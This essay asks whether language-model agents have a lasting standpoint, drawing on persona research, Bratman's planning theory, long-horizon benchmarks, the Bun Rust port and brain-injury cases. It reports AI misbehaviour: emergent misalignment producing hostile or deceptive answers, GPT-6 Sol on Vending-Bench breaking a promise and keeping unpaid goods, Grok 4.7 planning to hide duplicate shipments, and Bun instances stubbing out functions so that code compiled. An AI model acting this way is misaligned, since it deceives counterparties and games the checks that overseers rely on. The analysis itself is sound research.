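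Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these agents. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, and he accepts that a robotic vacuum cleaner with a map qualifies. Congdon objects that most of the account would apply equally well to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. He also points out that one instruction to play a villain can immediately reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. This is a serious problem for the view that a thread has a lasting standpoint. Such an instruction isn't a reason to break a promise to a surgeon, but it can stop the promise from guiding what the system does, even though the words of the promise remain in the thread.

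### What carries over from one token to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights persist through a conversation, which is too little to make a lasting individual. He calls the appearance of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, arguing that the characters in these conversations could plausibly have minds and psychological continuity, even when several instances produce one character.

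Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by looking at how the model works. It stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and retrieves the relevant ones when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens), and each connection carries 128 numbers.

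The amount of information matters because some of it resembles a belief or an intention. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. If a company switched models partway through the line, the new model would reread the transcript and compute its own intermediate results, which might lead to "habit" instead. Moving the same model to another computer usually involves rereading too, but the same weights reproduce almost the same results, so the model would still plan to write "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

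A transcript does leave out some of what guides a model. Suppose the first model has promised the surgeon 250 bags and plans to make the cancer ward a smaller offer, which it hasn't mentioned yet. The new model will read the promise but may never form the plan. The hospital could avoid this by having the model write down its plans. A virtual instance also lasts only as long as its conversation, but the surgeons need the reserve until September.

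### Role-play and persona vectors

Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a language model as playing roles. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the model as playing a character and refining the part as the conversation goes on. On this view, when the pharmacy system writes "I promised", the "I" refers to a character, and the same model could just as easily write the lines of a character who breaks promises. Shanahan has since suggested that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

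This explains why models change character so easily, but a model could still have a standpoint. If it played the same conscientious pharmacist all year, the character could keep every promise. The stability of the character is what matters, and researchers have begun to study it by examining models' internals.

At each step of processing, a model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or malice. Researchers can find one by prompting a model to show the trait, then to suppress it, and comparing its activity in the two cases. Pushing the activity along the vector makes the model show the trait, and pushing it the other way suppresses it.

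These vectors help explain a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of general questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. A few thousand coding examples could hardly have taught the model malicious opinions about politics or medicine. It seems that the model could already produce such answers, and that the training made them accessible by pushing its activity along a vector for malice.

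In another study, Lu and colleagues asked three open models to play 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and recorded their average activity in each. In one model, 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, while the other two needed 8 and 19. The direction that accounted for the most variation separated roles like the usual helpful assistant from more fantastical ones. During a conversation about its own experience, one model drifted along this direction and began to claim that it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call this persona Aura, a name they take from Chalmers.

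Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B to find out how the Aura persona persists. They took a conversation in which Aura had appeared and left the text unchanged, but edited the intermediate results stored for the model's own past replies, shifting them about 15% towards the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit, and a "language model" every time with it. So the persona depended partly on stored activity that does not appear in the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary, since it comes from one model and one conversation.

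They infer that three candidates deserve to be taken seriously: the virtual instance, the persona within one conversation, and the persona across all of a model's conversations. If the assistant turns into Aura halfway through a conversation, the virtual-instance view implies that one mind has changed its character, while the single-conversation persona view implies that a new mind has replaced the old one. The persona view gives each mind a coherent set of values, but it also implies, awkwardly, that Aura would begin its existence with access to the assistant's earlier plans and beliefs.

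On the third view, someone who loses her account and gets the same model to produce the same character again has found the same Aura. This view requires personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for those is partial. It also implies that one mind can believe contradictory things if users tell it different things in different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person's new belief usually replaces the old one, whereas contradictory beliefs in separate conversations may both persist unnoticed. If one persona ran both noon branches, it could promise the same 250 bags to the surgeon and to the cancer ward. A persona can therefore have stable values across conversations without having a single standpoint, which also requires shared beliefs and commitments.

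### An assistant that stopped being Paul

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied a persona that failed within a single thread. Paul was a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5. Its scaffold regularly sent it automated "heartbeat" messages to make it check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of these messages, the user sent an ordinary greeting on the chat service Discord. The system answered that Paul was someone else and that it had no direct access to Discord.

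Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona. But he saw no failures in 46 trials in which the model kept receiving its description of Paul, including an exact replay of the incident. The cause was a fault in the scaffold, which sent the description at the start of a session but left it out of every later turn, while still sending the conversation history.

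He then deliberately reproduced the fault. He counted a session as a failure if the model treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the user was writing on Discord, or gave the stock reply meant for heartbeats. The model failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the description was missing from later turns, and in none of 20 when it was present on every turn. A single heartbeat made all ten sessions in one group fail, and further heartbeats didn't raise the failure rate.

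Losing the description didn't always end the persona. When the model was talking with a person instead of responding to a heartbeat, and the conversation was rich in details about Paul, it didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Restoring the description brought Paul back, even within the same conversation.

The change could be hard to notice, because in 13 of the 37 failed sessions the model went back to chatting normally after the user corrected it. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked models that had recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" One of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had received the description throughout. Those figures use a scoring scheme that he developed after the people and models rating the answers disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar results, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

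Losing its persona made the system worse at its job. When corrected, it usually treated the correction as part of someone else's conversation, and a surgeon asking about her saline can't rely on a system that does that. So the identity a model adopts can affect how well it performs. But the remedy was to send a piece of text with every message, which the scaffold can do without deliberating, so the persona's continuity came from the model and scaffold together rather than from the model itself.

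The study covers one model and one scaffold, and its sessions compressed the scheduled heartbeats into a short time. It also relies on what models call themselves. Fraile Navarro didn't test whether a model that had gone back to being Claude would keep a promise it had made as Paul, which would measure continuity of standpoint more directly.

### A shared workspace within the model

A system can be integrated at each moment without being continuous over time. The best evidence for integration comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026), which draws on global workspace theory. According to this theory, most processes in the human brain are specialised and unconscious, but a small selection of information becomes available to many of them at once, and people can then report it and reason with it.

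To look for something similar in Claude, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. As Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains, it measures how a pattern of activity inside the model affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space and report that it has five properties of a workspace:

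- The model can report what is in it.
- The model can bring a concept into it on request and hold it there.
- It carries the intermediate steps of silent reasoning.
- Many different tasks can use the same content. Once "France" is active there, the model can give the country's capital, currency or continent.
- Most of the model's ordinary processing, such as producing correct grammar, doesn't depend on it.

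Anthropic also reports that when the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it indicates that some kinds of thinking depend on these representations. It also makes a language model look less like the dispatcher whose specialists never exchange information. A model can combine facts that are available together in its workspace, which is close to what Kant's condition requires.

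The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that they helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the paper changed partly in response. They are therefore well informed about the work, but their commentary isn't an independent replication. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's website, adds that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

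The workspace is evidence about what a model can combine at one point in its processing. It doesn't show that the model will keep a promise in July that it made in May. In Paul's case, for example, a model could have a working J-space while answering as Paul and an equally good one a minute later while answering as Claude. Fraile Navarro suggests using the Jacobian lens to find out whether the model still represents Paul after it has stopped answering as him.

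### Drawing the boundary for a purpose

There may be no single right way to count these agents. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit compares them to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system. One trunk can be felled while the others stand, yet the grove is also a single organism. Kulveit adds candidates to the usual list, such as a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates, a character that developers transfer to a different model, and all similar AI systems as a whole.

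He warns that treating AI systems like individual people can cause two opposite mistakes. Researchers may expect a model to have stable goals when its behaviour depends heavily on context. They may also overlook cooperation between instances that they think of as separate individuals. To illustrate the second mistake, he suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fight. A real contest is hard because you know what both hands are going to do. A hospital that uses one instance of a model to check another could have a similar problem.

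Courts will need some way to count AI agents even if philosophers never agree on one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a person who can answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out lasting AI agents with coherent goals, so that the threat of a penalty can influence what they do.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI could act on its behalf only by presenting a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give others limited permissions. Because the A-corp would own the money and computing power its AIs needed, those AIs would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A badly organised A-corp would waste its resources and eventually fail.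 Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

This resembles Korsgaard's argument about one body, except that the AIs share a bank account instead of a body. It is a prediction about incentives and may be wrong, since a company with muddled goals can survive for years if it makes enough money. If it is right, the AIs would be intelligent before they joined the A-corp, and their unity would come from its rules and budget.

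### What each answer would mean for the dispute

The evidence so far suggests that a language model has, at most, many short-lived standpoints, and that any longer continuity comes from the text a scaffold supplies. Further research could show that even these are an illusion, or that one of the candidates has a lasting standpoint.

If no candidate has a lasting standpoint, people who define intelligence by performance have nothing to revise, and they can cite today's models as examples of broad competence without a continuing subject. Kantians could reply that the models' competence isn't general because it breaks down in projects that last for months, a claim about performance that others can test. Or they could reply that the models' users supply the missing standpoint, but then they would have to explain why a record of the users' decisions couldn't do the same. Defenders of the organism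 view would expect software to lack a standpoint of its own, but they would still have to explain how the models do so much without one.

If one candidate has a lasting standpoint, Kantians would have an example of a machine that is both competent and unified. To show that competence requires unity, they would still need evidence that the machine does worse without its standpoint, and that a plain record of its commitments can't restore the lost performance. The engineering claim would gain more support, especially if developers kept finding that they couldn't train a broadly capable model without producing a lasting character. People who hope to build a passive oracle would then have to check whether training had given it unintended commitments.

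## Whether long tasks need an agent that continues

If language models fail at projects that last for months, as a Kantian might claim, the reason could be that such projects need an agent that continues. The philosopher Michael Bratman has given the best argument for this. It starts from the limits on time and computation that every real system has, so it doesn't depend on any view about consciousness, life or the meaning of "I".

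### Why limited agents need plans

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) objects to a common picture of rational choice, in which an agent compares all its available actions and takes the one with the highest expected utility. An agent with unlimited computing power could do this at every moment, but a real agent needs time to compare its options, and meanwhile the world may change in ways that make the comparison useless.

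Suppose the hospital pharmacy gets 40 requests for saline a day, and the system needs 15 minutes to compare every possible use of the stock. Doing this for every request would take ten hours a day. If the system decides in March to keep 400 bags for emergency surgery until September, it can check an ordinary request against the remaining stock in about a second. Even if two unusual requests a day need the full comparison, the daily work takes about half an hour.

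Once the agent has adopted a plan, the plan shapes its later reasoning. It raises problems, such as where to store 400 bags, and rules out options, such as selling them. It also supplies assumptions, so the system can work out July's orders expecting the reserve to still be there. This works only if the plan is stable, meaning that the agent doesn't reconsider it at every opportunity. The plan should also be partial, because nobody can foresee the details. In March, for example, the system doesn't have to decide who will deliver the wards' ordinary saline in July.

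In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman adds that plans organise people's lives socially as well as over time, as the reserve does when surgeons schedule operations around it. He regards the demands of planning as part of rationality. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks anyone who disregards them is incompetent at reasoning about what to do. His argument is therefore more relevant to general intelligence than Keshet's argument about owning commitments, which concerned responsibility.

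### How the planning architecture works

Bratman and his co-authors, who worked on AI at the research institute SRI International, turned this account of plans into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for getting things done. In the pharmacy, the design would work like this:

1. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the existing plans. The reserve leaves the ordinary wards 60 bags short each week, so it proposes buying from a second supplier or borrowing from a neighbouring hospital.
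2. An opportunity analyser proposes options when something changes in the world. The neighbouring hospital offers a scarce antibiotic in exchange for 100 bags from the reserve, so the analyser puts the exchange forward.
3. A compatibility filter checks each option against the plans. The second supplier and the loan pass, but the exchange fails because it would break into the reserve.
4. A filter override checks the same options against a set of conditions for reopening a plan. One condition is that a patient may die otherwise. A child in the hospital has an infection that only this antibiotic can treat, so the exchange gets a hearing after all.
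5. A deliberation process chooses between the second supplier and the loan, and decides whether the exchange is worth 100 reserved bags. Its decisions become part of the agent's plans.

The override only makes the system reconsider the exchange. It might still keep all 400 bags, perhaps because it can get the antibiotic elsewhere.

The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It can therefore be crude. Bratman and colleagues allow for "leaky" filters, which let some conflicting options through, and "clogged" ones, which block some harmless options.

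A plan can also become impossible, for instance if a burst pipe ruins the reserved bags. The larger plan to protect emergency surgery then has a gap, and the means-end reasoner searches for another way to fill it.

### When to reopen a plan

An agent can go wrong by reconsidering its plans too often or too rarely. Bratman and colleagues call it "cautious" when it reconsiders a plan and "bold" when it carries on. They illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace a terminal's screen, then finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering takes a moment and saves an expensive part. But if she finds instead that the screen can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement might take longer than the slightly better choice is worth.

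The same possibilities arise with the saline reserve.

| What happens | What the system does | Was that worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer recovers early | Reconsiders and releases most of the reserve | Yes |
| A slightly cheaper storeroom becomes free | Spends a morning reconsidering and saves £10 | No |
| A ward repeats a request for reserved bags | Reconsiders and refuses again | No |
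| A ward repeats a request for reserved bags | Carries on, and would have refused anyway | Yes |
| A slightly cheaper storeroom becomes free | Carries on and gives up the £10 | Yes |
| A supplier warns that 150 reserved bags will expire in June | Carries on and wastes them | No |

No design can always get this right. To reopen its plans only when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, an agent would have to know the result beforehand, and then it wouldn't need to deliberate. If an engineer makes the override more sensitive, the agent will save the expiring bags but waste more mornings on storerooms. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

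An open environment makes the override harder to design, because nobody can list in advance every event that should reopen a plan. The regulator's new rule on substitutes might affect the saline reserve even though it doesn't mention saline. A language model could check each notice for effects on existing plans, but this takes more computation than matching events against a list, and the model could miss the connection. Deciding when to reopen a plan is a more serious difficulty for an artificial planner than keeping the plan, which needs only a file.

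### From a lasting plan to a lasting agent

Bratman's argument shows that something has to last from March to September and constrain what happens in between, but not that the same agent has to last. In the 1988 design, the plans are in a store that the other processes consult. If engineers replaced the deliberation process with a fresh copy every hour and left the store alone, the filter would still protect the 400 bags.

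In this design, a stored plan does most of what commitment contributes to the agent's performance, because the filter reads the plan and rejects whatever conflicts with it. A defender of the continuing agent could object that a stored sentence isn't a commitment, but that is true of a sentence that nobody reads. Commitment also involves knowing when to give the plan up. If the note reads only "400 bags reserved", a new instance can't judge whether the manufacturer's recovery matters. A better note would state who needs the bags, what caused the shortage, who is relying on the reserve and what would justify releasing it. An instance with that note could deliberate about the reserve in July even if it wasn't there in March.

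Bratman has suggested that people and machines may differ here. In a paper on the stability of intentions, he considers a two-tier approach, which roughly means judging habits of keeping or reconsidering plans by their consequences, then judging particular decisions by those habits. He defends a restricted version for "reflective, planning agents like us", but conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the design of an artificial planner with limited resources. If he is right, engineers could decide how readily the pharmacy system should reconsider its plans by working out which setting serves the hospital best. The system might not need whatever else makes it reasonable for a reflective person to stick to a plan.

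### Short-lived workers and shared records

The rival account is that written records provide the continuity. An instance starts up, reads what it needs, does one job, records the result and stops. The next instance learns from notes what others have decided and why. A task list shows what remains, and tests show whether finished work functions as intended. The project can continue for months even though no instance runs for more than an hour.

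Tests can make a long project reliable even when the instances working on it are not. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an instance succeeds at each with a probability of one half. If one failure ruins the project, the chance of finishing is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a test catches every failure, and up to five instances can try each step. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%, and the chance of completing all ten steps is about 73%. This assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of the same model may keep making the same mistake. It also assumes that the test is perfect and that a failed attempt does no damage, which is true when the pharmacy redoes a calculation but not when it has already given a patient the wrong drug.

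Chang would also keep this continuity outside the model, in a coordination layer whose record of commitments would let the system roll back to an earlier state. He argues that training a model to reason for longer doesn't supply such a layer. But somebody still has to decide what to record. An instance may omit a fact that seems unimportant in May but turns out to matter in August, and the August instance can't get clarification from the earlier one.

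### The notebook case

Is a record of this kind part of one continuing agent, or does it replace one? *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, compares two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

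Clark and Chalmers don't count every written fact as someone's belief. They count the facts in Otto's notebook as his beliefs because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also put the information there because he had accepted it earlier.

The pharmacy's log could meet similar conditions, since the scaffold sends it to every instance and each instance relies on it. If the log is therefore part of the agent, the log and the short-lived instances together make up one agent that continues from March to September. Someone who thinks that long tasks need a continuing agent could then count this arrangement as one. But this makes the claim much weaker, because a file and a series of short-lived instances would be enough to satisfy it.

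There is also good reason to doubt the comparison, because Otto is a living person who persists between uses of his notebook. He still wants to see the exhibition while he is looking up the address. Even people with severe amnesia, who lose much more than Otto does, remain the same living people while they consult their notes. The notebook extends an agent who already exists, whereas the log would have to turn a succession of separate instances into an agent.

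Yet a stranger who picks up the notebook could find the museum. For most of the pharmacy's work, it makes no practical difference whether we say one agent has consulted its memory or a new agent has read an old agent's notes. But the choice may affect how much an instance trusts the log. An instance that treats the log as its own memory will act on it at once, while one that treats it as someone else's testimony may check it first. Acting at once saves time but puts the hospital at risk if someone has tampered with the log.

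### Time horizons and the effect of a harness

METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates rose from under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

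This is a large change for systems with little or no lasting memory of their own. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. During a task, continuity comes from the text in the model's context window and from the scaffold that runs its tools. A model can therefore do work that would take a person two days and keep no memory of it afterward.

But the promise to the surgeons lasts four months, from May to September, which is far longer than two working days. The horizon also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish much sooner and never have to keep a commitment overnight. A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in a pharmacy. The estimates are strong evidence that models can do more than brief tasks, but they don't show what would happen over months.

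Results on ARC-AGI-3 indicate more clearly where the continuity lies. The test puts a system into unfamiliar interactive games without explaining the rules, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and use what it learns. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. These features control what earlier material the model can still draw on.

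The model was the same both times, so the difference of about 37 points came from the software around it. In the lower-scoring run, the model mostly lacked a suitable way to handle its own history, though a critic who saw only that score might have concluded that it lacked an ability needed to explore a new world. A defender of the continuing agent could plausibly reply that the better harness helped by giving the model more continuity. But this was continuity of information, and engineers supplied it without adding a subject that weighs reasons.

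The two scores can't show which feature of the harness caused the difference between them. The games also end, and nobody outside them relies on the player's promises. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench is closer to the pharmacy, because an early mistake can cause trouble months later. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which a model ran a simulated vending machine business. Each job was simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but a run could take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others got stuck in irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

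Petersson found no clear relation between when a run failed and when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) became full, so the failures weren't simply due to old information dropping out. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning made models' errors less consistent. It also counts against the simplest version of the rival account, in which a good enough record is enough to complete a long task, because the worker also has to use the record properly.

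Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives models better tools for taking notes and setting reminders than the original did. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average.

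According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the model's context holds 69,000 tokens and the software trims what doesn't fit. If that figure is right, the context can hold only about a thousandth of what the model writes in a year. Anything older can affect what the model does only through its notes, its reminders or the state of the business, such as the stock in its storeroom.

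Models have become much better at this. These are average balances after a year:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November that relays Andon Labs' results. The others come from Andon Labs' own pages from September. Andon Labs says that the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. This is evidence against the Kantian prediction that models break down over a long project, at least in this simulation.

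Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the best model's balance. That figure is a calculation, not the result of a person playing for a year. The gap doesn't have to come from a lack of continuity, since a model could remember everything and still choose poor products or bargain badly.

Several factors affected Claude Fable 5.2's balance. 新智元 reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap, and it mistook customers' complaints for test questions. Because it placed small orders, it missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its low score. The balance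 alone doesn't show how much of the rest came from poor memory.

A high balance doesn't show that a model keeps its commitments, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, one of the best performers, sold stock it had promised to withdraw and kept goods it had never paid for. If the pharmacy system treated the surgeons' saline this way, it would fail at continuity of standpoint, however well it managed the budget.

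Grok 4.7 did something closer to planning in Bratman's sense. After receiving duplicate shipments by mistake, it wrote in its notes a policy of hiding the shipments. A written policy settles a question, so the model doesn't have to reconsider it at later steps. The continuity came partly from the model, which wrote the policy, and partly from the scaffold, which kept the note. The case also shows that a plan can be stable even if a good deliberator would not endorse it.

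The benchmark can't show how a model would settle a conflict among its aims, because the model is told that only the final bank balance counts. The pharmacy system has no such instruction when the director and the head of the cancer ward disagree. Every model on the leaderboard also has the same tools, so comparing their scores can't show how well any of them would do without its notes.

### How one engineer and many instances ported Bun

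Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in enough detail to show what kept it coherent. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

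The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. Each workflow was a loop that gave instances one kind of job.

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Other instances compiled a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Reviewers checked the table and the guide for conflicts.
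3. After a trial on three files, the instances translated all 1,448. One instance wrote each translation, two looked for faults, and another made the corrections.
4. Nothing worked yet. The instances listed about 16,000 errors in a file, and that list became their next set of tasks.
5. They then worked through the failures in Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

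The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the main translation took about two days, so most of the 11 days went to making the translated code work. Sumner merged the new version after it passed every test on all six platforms. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new version was already in everyday use.

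The guide, the table, the error lists and the tests provided much of the continuity, so no instance had to remember the project. In one way, the project benefited because its instances didn't share a history. Sumner gave the reviewers only the proposed changes, without the reasoning of the instance that wrote them, and told them to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the program would release a piece of memory while another component was still using it, then release it again. The code had compiled and looked plausible, and a reviewer who had followed the writer's reasoning might have found it convincing too. This is a good reason to have more than one standpoint in a project, and it resembles how agents at the simulated mathematics conference objected to the fake proofs.

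The record also failed to ensure that one planned fix was made. The port needed a number that determined how many file names Bun could store. The correct value was 2,048, but an instance put in 64 temporarily and wrote in a comment that a later phase would correct it. Nobody did, and the merged version had a limit of 270,272 names instead of 8.4 million. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. In Bratman's terms, the plan had a gap that no means-end reasoner came back to fill. An engineer who had worked on the port throughout might have remembered, though people forget temporary fixes too. The team has since fixed this and the other 18 known faults that the port introduced.

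The port can't show that instances with a good record can manage without a continuing agent, because they had one in Sumner. For most of the 11 days, he read the workflows' output and looked for problems. Early on, instances sharing the same copy of the code ran commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work, and he had the instructions changed to forbid this. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some instances replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. The code compiled but no longer did its job, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He usually corrected the process instead of repairing the code himself.

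Sumner performed the function of Bratman's filter override by deciding when something had gone wrong that the plan didn't cover. He had also chosen the plan, which was to translate everything at once and keep the new program as similar as possible to the old one. That similarity made his job easier than running a pharmacy, because the old program and its tests already defined success. A hospital has no test suite to show whether saline should go to surgery or to the cancer ward. Perhaps a fresh instance every hour could have replaced Sumner, given a record of his aims and an instruction to check whether the work still served them, but we can't tell from the port because he was there throughout.

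## What brain injury shows about ability and unity

Brain injuries sometimes let us compare how people perform with and without a particular ability, whereas nobody could test how the Bun port would have gone without Sumner. A person may lose the ability to organise a project, or all memory of past events, and still answer difficult questions well. Everyone in this dispute accepts that people are generally intelligent, so these cases are evidence about how far general intelligence depends on unity.

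### An accountant who could not run his life

The patient known as EVR was a successful 35-year-old accountant when doctors found a large tumour pressing on his frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Surgeons removed it, but the underside and lower inner surfaces of both lobes were damaged. Eslinger and Damasio described his case in 1985, and Loring and Meador (2006) retell it in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. EVR returned to work after three months, then left to invest in a building business with a former colleague and lost all his savings. Several employers dismissed him because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, and his second marriage also ended in divorce.

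Two years after the operation, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance (mostly non-verbal) IQ of 108 and a score of 140 on a memory scale. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a review of similar cases, puts his IQ at over 130. He also did well on a card-sorting test in which people work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. His judgement about other people's problems was good. When examiners described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient because the patient had been forced into cannibalism to survive, EVR replied that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man, not to judge him. One evaluation concluded that his difficulties were emotional rather than neurological.

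EVR was a little like the oracle, since he could say what someone ought to do but couldn't run his own affairs. His case supports Chen and colleagues' claim that intelligence can exist without autonomy, but it also supports their critics, who doubt that good answers are enough for an open environment.

It's less clear that EVR lacked deliberation. Before buying anything small, he carefully compared brands, prices and ways of paying, and *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. In Bratman's terms, he was too "cautious", because he deliberated when the choice wasn't worth the time. A Kantian might say he failed to treat his conclusions as binding, but he acted on his decision to leave his job, with disastrous results. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, fits that description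 better. His doctor wrote that Gage made many plans and abandoned each almost as soon as he had arranged it.

Loring and Meador also describe two patients who seemed to act on whatever was around them. When the neurologist François Lhermitte quietly said "museum" in an apartment, one patient, an engineer, began to study the pictures as if he were in a gallery. Both patients thought they were acting of their own accord. So people's belief that an action is their own is poor evidence that they weighed any reasons for it.

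### Six tasks in fifteen minutes

Most standard tests give people little chance to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes, according to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) tried two tests that provide this chance. In one, patients had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks, with rules about order and timing. In the other, they had to complete a list of errands on a shopping street while following a set of rules.

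The three patients had head injuries that affected the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal function. But they had severe difficulty with the open-ended tests and typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients couldn't bring an intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it.

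The failure to correct the temporary limit in the Bun port was similar. Reminders may help in both cases. Manly and colleagues found in 2002 that patients did better at a task of this kind when they occasionally heard a sound meant to return their attention to the overall goal. The device that makes the sound doesn't need to understand the goal, although the patient does.

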